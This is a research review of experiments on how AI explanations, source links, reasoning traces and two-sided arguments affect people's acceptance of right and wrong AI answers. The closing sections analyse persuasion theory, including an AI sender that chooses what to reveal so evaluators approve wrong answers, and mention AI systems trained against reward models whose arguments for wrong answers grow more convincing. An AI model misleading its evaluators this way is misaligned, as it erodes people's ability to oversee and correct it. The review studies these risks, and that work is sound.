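| Hard task, clear explanation, half the reward (b = 50, s = 40, v = 8) | 40 | 16 | 10 |

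On the easy task, people have no reason to follow the AI blindly, with or without an explanation. On the hard task, they do, unless the explanation is clear and the reward is large enough to justify the effort of reading it. Explanations should therefore help most when a task is hard, the explanation is easy to check, and mistakes have serious consequences.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes, because they could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of task. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. The easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its route. When its suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

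After practice rounds with feedback, participants solved the test mazes without feedback. Those with easy and medium mazes solved 30, and the AI was wrong on six. Those with hard mazes solved 15 because each took longer. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted, also called the false-positive rate.

The table gives the main effects. Each number is the difference between two conditions in a statistical model and isn't in percentage points. A positive number means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the second condition.

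| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only vs. highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only vs. highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only vs. highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
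| Low bonus vs. high bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Suggestion only vs. highlighted route (new participants) | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The first study had 340 participants. Highlighted routes made no clear difference to overreliance on the easy mazes but reduced it on the hard ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes, but the result was too uncertain to confirm it. In an unplanned analysis, highlighted routes also raised overall accuracy on the hard mazes.

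In the second study, the researchers recruited another 170 people and described the route in words, such as "left, up, right". A written route contains the same information as a highlighted one, but the reader has to trace it through the maze step by step. People accepted more wrong suggestions with written routes than with highlighted ones, and about as many as people who received no explanation. This comparison is a little weaker than the first because the researchers reused the earlier participants for the highlighted routes instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

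A small third study tested how far overreliance could fall. The interface drew the AI's route in blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer when the error is obvious, but the design isn't practical, because a system that could detect where its own reasoning failed could also withhold the answer.

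The fourth study varied pay for 114 people on hard mazes. Each person earned one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. Highlighted routes again reduced overreliance, which confirms the first study's main result with new participants. In the last study, 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, worth 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation but was worth fewer credits. The number of credits they would give up measured how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

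The maze results show that explanations can reduce the acceptance of wrong answers and that the amount of effort they save matters. But mazes suit explanations unusually well, because the AI's route was valid whenever its answer was right and broken whenever its answer was wrong. Checking the route therefore always showed whether the answer was right. The highlighted words in a review are not linked to the right answer in this way.

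Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account also explains the earlier results, because judging the reviews may have been too easy for explanations to save any effort, and the LSAT explanations may have been too complicated to make checking easier. The pay for judging reviews is also consistent with their account. Excluding the bonus, someone who accepted the AI's judgement without reading the review lost less than one cent per review on average, because a right answer was worth five cents and the AI was wrong 16% of the time.

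The account explains more easily why explanations failed to help than why they did harm. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people should accept wrong answers about as often as before, as they did with the written routes. But on two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people did worse with an explanation when the AI was wrong. The explanation may have made it easier to do a poor check. A participant who reads only the highlighted words in a review sees mainly the evidence for the AI's answer, and may stop before the sentence that contradicts it. The explanation may instead have made the answer more convincing. Both would produce the same choices, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

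### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Many researchers had instead tried to make explanations faithful, meaning accurate about how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A list of the thousands of numbers inside a model might be perfectly faithful, but no user could check an answer with it. A justification that the AI produced afterwards might misdescribe its reasoning and still let the user confirm the answer.

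Explanations in the same format, such as highlighted text, can differ in whether they let people verify the AI's answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights that fact in a trusted source, the user doesn't need to read further. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have hated the film.

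Explanations can also mislead in two ways that the maze studies excluded. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as in the film review. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead a careful user to reject the answer. Even in a maze, an unbroken route proves that a way out exists, but a broken route doesn't prove that there is none.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld classified 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanations didn't let people check the AI's recommendation, and people working with the AI didn't outperform the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations allowed checking, and people working with the AI outperformed either alone. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people working with the AI outperformed either alone even though the explanations didn't allow checking, but they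 had also done so when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known, and they don't present their list as a systematic review. At least one of their five supporting cases is also disputable. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues list it among experiments in which the AI would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues do note that Feng and Boyd-Graber didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. The maze studies are better evidence that checking matters, because they varied how easy it was to check while keeping the task the same.

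Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by a decision's outcome. Their second example is a pair of identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied on it once, though the lender had no way to tell the applications apart. The objection is strong for predictions about people's future behaviour but weaker for mazes and LSAT questions, because someone with enough time and skill could have worked out the right answers.

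### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can make it harder for people to skip checks that take effort. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that push people to think about a task before they accept an answer. One version requires people to make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, and another makes them wait for it.

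According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing functions reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but they also reduced acceptance of right ones. This second effect can cancel much of the benefit. If an AI is right three times in four, a one-point drop in the percentage of right recommendations people accept offsets a three-point drop in the percentage of wrong ones, assuming people who reject a wrong answer then find the right one. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Fok and Weld add that forcing functions make decisions slower and more tiring, so a company that listens to its users may be tempted to remove them.

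Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own first and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined because the best scores participants could have achieved differed between the groups.

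People may also become attached to an answer they have already given. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw the AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for a correct AI answer to help them, and a wrong AI answer misled them in 1.7% of cases.

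Teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it and the other had the right one, failing to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The study had no group that saw the AIs' answers first, so it can't show whether committing to an answer caused this. It does show that a wrong answer from an AI can do harm by confirming a mistake people have already made.

### How general the pattern is

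*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) found a different result for explanations based on important features. In the study, 121 people decided whether to approve 12 loan applications. The AI was right about eight and wrong about four. People accepted 62.0% of its wrong recommendations without an explanation and 62.5% when they saw how important each feature, such as income or credit score, was to the model. These importance scores described the model as a whole, so they couldn't help anyone judge a particular application. When people instead saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each choice, they accepted 70.9% of its wrong recommendations, but with so few participants this increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

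Participants in the same study relied on the AI both too much and too little. Across all three groups, they accepted about 65% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 18% of the right ones. On average, each participant accepted 2.6 wrong recommendations and rejected 1.5 right ones.

Reviews of the research also give little reason to expect explanations to help in general. Jakubik and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations don't necessarily improve people's decisions. A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covers people working with AI, with or without explanations. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, these combinations often do worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. They are more likely to succeed when people are better at the task than the AI, or when the AI does only part of it. A combination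 can do worse than the AI alone because people reject its right answers, or worse than people alone because they accept its wrong ones, so the overall result doesn't show which mistake people made.

Underreliance persists even when people receive a lot of help. In a study by Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers used an AI assistant to fact-check sentences that were difficult for it. The version that helped most when the assistant was right included reasoning written by a language model. With this version, people still misjudged 14% of the sentences that the assistant had rated correctly, and they did significantly worse than unaided people on sentences that it had rated incorrectly.

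Whether people trust an AI too much or too little can also depend on what they are deciding. In a trivia study by Gor and colleagues, teams that could read an AI's answer before using it ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. On another type of question, the AIs could answer for the team unless the players had muted them, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Here the teams more often trusted an AI for too long, making 73% of their decisions to mute one later than would have been best, often after it had already answered wrongly.

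## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Unlike a classifier, a language model usually gives reasons with its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this is because people prefer longer responses and developers train models on those preferences. An explanation could help a reader catch a mistake, since a bad argument may contain a false step or a contradiction, but it could also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

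### Checking facts with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because people had written them, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had picked for each claim. A third saw ChatGPT's explanation, which included its verdict on the claim, and a fourth saw both the explanation and the passages. The last group saw two explanations without a verdict, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT had the ten passages as input whenever it wrote an explanation, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts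 from 59.5% to 78%.

People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Judging a claim took about one minute with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But the explanation's effect depended heavily on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| Help on screen | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
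|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments on both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Each claim was either true or false. People given only ChatGPT's explanation accepted 87% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its incorrect ones. If they had followed ChatGPT every time, they would have scored about 78%, slightly more than the 74% they achieved by also using their own judgement.

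The figures for wrong verdicts are uncertain because each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts. Judging by how much participants varied, the 14-point drop from 49% to 35% is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The 19-point gap between the explanation and the passages is somewhat more reliable, at about 2.2 standard errors.

People who accepted ChatGPT's verdict often wrote that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Others wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Their trust had little to do with the quality of the explanation, and the verdict alone might have had the same effect. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

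### The same answer with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and noticed that people's reliance on it depended on explanations, links to sources and whether an explanation contradicted itself. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people to separate the effects of these features.

The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, had two possible answers. The researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each one, ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, wrote one explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting the wrong answer. The researchers then made a version of each response with the explanation deleted. They also made versions with links to three web pages, which they had collected from the AI search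 engine Perplexity.

Every participant answered eight questions and saw one response to each, supposedly from an AI called "Theta". The eight responses covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
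|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged over responses with and without links, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and 7 points when it was wrong, each with a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. People became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, with no clear change in how well they told the two apart. The evidence that explanations raised agreement with wrong answers comes mainly from the responses with links. Without links, that agreement rose by only 4.6 points, which could be due to chance.

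The levels of agreement in the table need more careful interpretation than the differences between them. Most people in the pilot study had got these questions wrong on their own, so many participants who agreed with a wrong answer probably believed it already. This also explains why people agreed with answers without explanations more often when those answers were wrong.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants more confident and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer included an explanation. In ordinary use, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

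Some of the effect may come from distrust of answers without explanations. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and one found it "too hard to trust". Each participant saw answers with and without explanations, which may have made the unexplained ones look worse than they would have alone.

People also seem to overestimate a model's accuracy when they read the explanations it writes by default. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found this by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence.

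### Links to sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links were more useful than explanations. On average, links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8. An overall loss of trust would have lowered agreement with right answers too.

Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had none. More than half of the overall improvement on wrong answers therefore came from the quarter of cases in which people clicked. People chose when to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or suspicious. The smaller improvement when people didn't click is harder to explain, because an unopened link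 shows little more than its address. That improvement may be partly due to chance.

People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question but still kept the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links were a best case in one respect, since they led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources didn't support, and ChatGPT invented medical references. Bad links could make a wrong answer more credible to the many readers who never open them.

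An explanation can undo part of the benefit of good evidence. When Theta was wrong but provided links, adding an explanation raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong. People scored 54% with the passages alone and 43% with the explanation added, although the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. They spent about as long on each claim with both (2.7 minutes) as with the passages alone (2.5 minutes), so they don't seem to have skipped the passages.

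Quotations in an explanation have some of the same advantages and drawbacks as links. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, players dropped a wrong answer 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers also tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a right answer. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, how well the explanation used evidence, was among the six best predictors of both.

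These players also saw each AI's answer and its confidence score, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanation. When they changed their answer, the most common reason was that the AIs agreed with each other (54.8% of cases), and an explanation was the reason in only 4.4%.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Contradictions were one of the main signs that helped people reject wrong answers. In Si and colleagues' study, they accounted for 40.7% of the cases in which people with only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death and burial in those same states. One participant noticed that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

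Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

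Kim and colleagues also write that people relied less on explanations with contradictions than on answers with no explanation. The evidence for this is much weaker. People agreed with 73.2% of the unexplained wrong answers, 3.5 points more than when the explanation contained a contradiction, and that gap is smaller than its standard error. The contradictions also arose by accident, in explanations for only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. A better test would compare the same explanation with and without a contradiction.

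Kim and colleagues propose software that finds contradictions and highlights them for readers. This would help only if models kept contradicting themselves. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training against a reward model made arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so evaluators lost this warning sign.

### Problems that readers can't solve

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement.

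The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long working it produced before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by another model, DeepSeek V3.

The table gives their results, with d′ (discrimination) and c (more negative when people accept answers more readily) worked out from the acceptance rates.

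| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

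Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their data don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 0.2 points. The conclusion fits supporting explanations slightly better, but they raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points.

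False trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, although the paper's introduction also claims that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote and attribute it to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave participants useful information for judging the answer.

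The values of d′ and c partly support the researchers' claim. People who saw a trace became readier to accept answers in general (c), but they also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (d′), about as much as people who saw arguments on both sides. These two changes cancelled out on wrong answers, so seeing a trace did not raise acceptance of them.

This reading is uncertain too, since each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, and possibly more because each person made several judgements. The study could have missed an effect of traces on acceptance of wrong answers as large as 14 points in either direction. Traces' effect on right answers is about twice its standard error, but the rise in d′ is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The gains from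 two-sided arguments, 7.3 points on both right and wrong answers, are each about one standard error. The main text gives no significance tests, and the data are far too weak to support its claim that only two-sided arguments improve discrimination.

The benefit of traces, if it is real, may come from how the model produces them. The model writes a trace before it settles on an answer, and the trace can include doubts and repeated checks that give a reader some idea of how reliable the answer is. DeepSeek V3 wrote its supporting explanations afterwards, when it was told to defend an answer that had already been chosen. The study didn't test whether readers used the doubts and checks in traces to judge the answers.

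As in Bansal and colleagues' study, readers' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. People found the supporting explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, even though another model had written it. They found the actual trace helpful 56.5% of the time. The published figures imply that people accepted about 84% of the wrong answers whose trace they found helpful and about 22% of the other wrong answers. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

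### Arguments on both sides

To counter one-sided persuasion, Si and colleagues showed people arguments on both sides of a claim. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people judged 56% of claims correctly with these arguments, compared with 35% when they saw ChatGPT's verdict and a single explanation. But when the verdict was right, the two-sided arguments lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If its accuracy is a, switching to two-sided arguments changes people's accuracy by 21(1 − a) − 14a percentage points, so people become more accurate only when a is below 60%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would lose about 10 points. The switch would still make sense in that case if accepting a wrong answer did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a dangerous drug dose. Palod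 and colleagues' figures give a similar break-even point of about 64% when two-sided arguments replace a supporting explanation.

The drawback of showing two explanations in Si and colleagues' study may be partly due to the lack of a verdict from ChatGPT. People who saw one explanation could adopt ChatGPT's conclusion, while those who saw two had to decide which was better. Palod and colleagues showed the AI's answer with both arguments, and their participants accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone.

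Many of Si and colleagues' participants chose whichever side seemed stronger, a method that works only if the true side has the better argument. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly put him fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers who saw only the two arguments couldn't tell which argument had the source wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by comparison, judges had a tool that verified quotations.

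In about a quarter of the explanations of their decisions, participants mentioned that both sides had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed which side the evidence supported. A model that could argue equally well for either side would not give readers this clue.

Extra arguments can even worsen judgement when people already know the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question they used the right answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Participants saw one answer at a time and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier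 study.

| Arguments shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Social: gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | General: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

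Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the plausibility ratings of right and wrong answers. Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible, but they also made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible. Arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of right answers and barely changed those of wrong answers.

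These ratings don't measure acceptance. People still rated the right answers well above the wrong ones on average, so many would probably have chosen correctly between them. Giving a wrong answer a higher rating can also be reasonable. A dropped glass usually breaks, but it is fair to find a bounce less far-fetched after reading an argument that the glass might have landed on a trampoline. The ratings without arguments came from a different study, so differences between the raters could explain some of the changes in the table. But the ratings with supporting and opposing arguments were both new, so those differences can't explain why wrong answers scored almost a full point higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one.

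Palod and colleagues' results also suggest that two-sided arguments work best for people who know something about a problem but not the answer. When participants thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer at once, they did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with two-sided arguments (61.5%). These subgroups are small, particularly the second, but the pattern fits Palta and colleagues' finding that arguments can make a distinction less clear to people who already see it.

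### Training explanations on people's decisions

By October 2026, developers had replaced all the models used in these experiments with more capable ones. Si and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Kim and colleagues and Palta and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Palod and colleagues used R1, V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models are probably wrong less often, but their mistakes may be harder to spot.

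Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used more recent models, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. They also tried to train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. Participants decided whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The human posts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each. The explanations listed features to look for, such as informal phrases, but never stated whether the author was human.

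The researchers collected explanations from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, then gave them to 2,452 volunteers who judged whether posts were written by a human or an AI. The volunteers were right in only 51.3% of their 21,263 decisions. They judged 61.2% of the human posts to be human, but also 58.8% of the AI posts, so they could barely tell the two apart. Every group had explanations, so the result doesn't show how the explanations affected accuracy.

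Shu and colleagues then used these decisions to build a simulator, a small model that predicts how people will decide when they see a given post and explanation. It plays the same role as a reward model in RLHF, but it gives high scores to explanations that are likely to lead people to the right decision, whether or not people would approve of them. If q is the predicted probability of a right decision, the reward is

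r = max(1 + log q, −5)

The logarithm penalises badly misleading explanations especially heavily. Raising q from 5% to 10% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 100%. Other terms in the training objective penalised long explanations and large departures from the original model.

The researchers trained Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on this reward. For comparison, they trained three more versions with other rewards. One used a simulator built from Qwen 3.6's own decisions instead of people's. Another rewarded the model for reaching the right verdict itself, and the third trained it on explanations that an AI judge preferred. Then 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions with explanations from one of the four versions.

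The first column of results comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between posts and between participants. The other two are simple percentages.

| What the training rewarded | Estimated accuracy | Human posts judged human | AI posts judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by people (simulated) | 63.7% | 68.0% | 37.0% |
| Right decisions by a language model (simulated) | 55.1% | 61.2% | 50.9% |
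| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 59.0% | 52.7% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 57.7% | 54.3% |

With the explanations trained on people's decisions, participants recognised more of the human posts and mistook fewer of the AI posts for human, so they were telling the two apart better and not just giving one answer more often. The gain of more than eight points over the next-best version is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The researchers tested the explanations on new people, so they know that the training did more than exploit flaws in the simulator.

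The weak result for the AI judge matters for preference training in general because it suggests that an explanation can appeal to a judge and still mislead readers. Even when a post came from an AI, the judge chose an explanation that pointed to signs of human writing 83.6% of the time. The judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what training on people's preferences would have done. Language models are also unreliable substitutes for people on this task. When Shu and colleagues had one make the same kind of decision, it was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers. Palta and colleagues found that supporting arguments made right answers seem more plausible to language models but less plausible to people.

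It is less clear how the trained explanations helped. Shu and colleagues left out verdicts so that people would look at the post and judge for themselves, but the choice of features can imply a verdict. For example, a hint to look for "neatly balanced" phrases suggests that an AI wrote the post, and a hint to look for spelling mistakes suggests that a person did. In the first round of data, people judged AI posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints used words associated with AI writing, but only 37.3% when the hints used words associated with human writing. Training could therefore succeed by teaching the model to identify who wrote a post and hint at the answer, without making people any better at assessing the evidence.

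The model was probably capable of this, since the version rewarded for its own verdicts identified the author correctly 85.7% of the time. People might have scored higher than 63.7% if they had seen such a verdict and followed it. Shu and colleagues don't report the final experiment's accuracy separately for posts where the hints point the wrong way, which researchers would need to tell whether the trained explanations help people resist mistakes.

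## What the results say about persuasion

Some people in these experiments accepted wrong answers because they found an argument convincing, while others missed a bug or ran out of time to check. Only the first group was persuaded in the everyday sense. Economists use "persuasion" to mean influencing what people do by controlling the information they receive, and their theory sets a limit on how often a careful person should be wrong.

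*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint about AI systems that promise to follow instructions and then don't, applies the theory to RLHF. It describes a system trained with RLHF as "succeeding at the persuasion task RLHF trained it for". That description is accurate only if the training and the people who judge its results meet the theory's assumptions.

### Persuading a rational evaluator

The theory comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she correctly updates her beliefs on the evidence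 using Bayes' rule.

To apply the same numbers to AI answers, suppose 30% of answers are right and an evaluator approves any answer she thinks is at least 50% likely to be right. A sender can tell which answers are right and wants as many approvals as possible. Before seeing the answers, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and the evaluator knows the rule.

Out of 100 answers, 30 are right and 70 are wrong. The sender's best rule is to label all 30 right answers "good", along with 30 wrong ones picked at random. The other 40 are labelled "bad". An answer labelled "good" then has exactly a 50% chance of being right, so the evaluator approves it. If the sender added one more wrong answer to the "good" group, the chance would drop below 50% and the evaluator would reject the whole group.

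| Sender's rule | Right answers approved (T) | Wrong answers approved (F) | Approval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Reveal everything | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Best rule for the sender | 100% | 42.9% | 60% | 30% |

The sender gets the evaluator to approve every right answer and 3/7 of the wrong ones. She knows that only 30% of the answers are right, yet she approves 60%. Her error rate is 30%, the same as if she had rejected everything, so the labels neither help nor harm her.

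More generally, when the share of right answers, a, is below 50%, the sender can get a/(1 − a) of the wrong answers approved. This is 11% when a is 10% and 67% when a is 40%. When at least half the answers are right, the evaluator approves everything by default, and the sender does best by revealing nothing useful.

The sender can't raise the evaluator's average belief. Of 100 answers, the evaluator considers 40 certainly wrong and gives each of the others a 50% chance of being right. That averages 30%, the true share of correct answers. So approval can rise without any rise in correctness, even when nobody is gullible.

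### The limit on a rational evaluator's errors

An evaluator who understands the sender's rule can always ignore the message, so on average it can't make her worse off. Let m be a message, P(m) the share of answers that come with it, and pₘ the share of those answers that are right. If she approves whenever pₘ is at least 50%, then

error = Σ P(m) × min(pₘ, 1 − pₘ) ≤ min(a, 1 − a)

The right-hand side is the lower of two error rates: hers if she approves everything and hers if she rejects everything. A change in the sender's rule can still raise both F and her error rate. In the worked case, moving from full disclosure to the sender's best rule raises F from 0% to 42.9% and her error rate from 0% to 30%, which is the highest error rate any rule can cause.

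Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this kind of problem to several judgements at once. A person guesses each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and an AI that can see the string gains whenever she guesses 1. She is like an evaluator judging a batch of answers, with 1 standing for a right answer. When the digits are independent, the AI's best rule for sending messages leaves her with exactly the score she would get without them. When the digits are related, she may also learn something about other digits from a message about one, so she can benefit, but the AI's best rule can remove at most half of her expected errors. For ten answers, each 30% likely to be right, her expected errors would fall from 3 to no fewer than 1.5.

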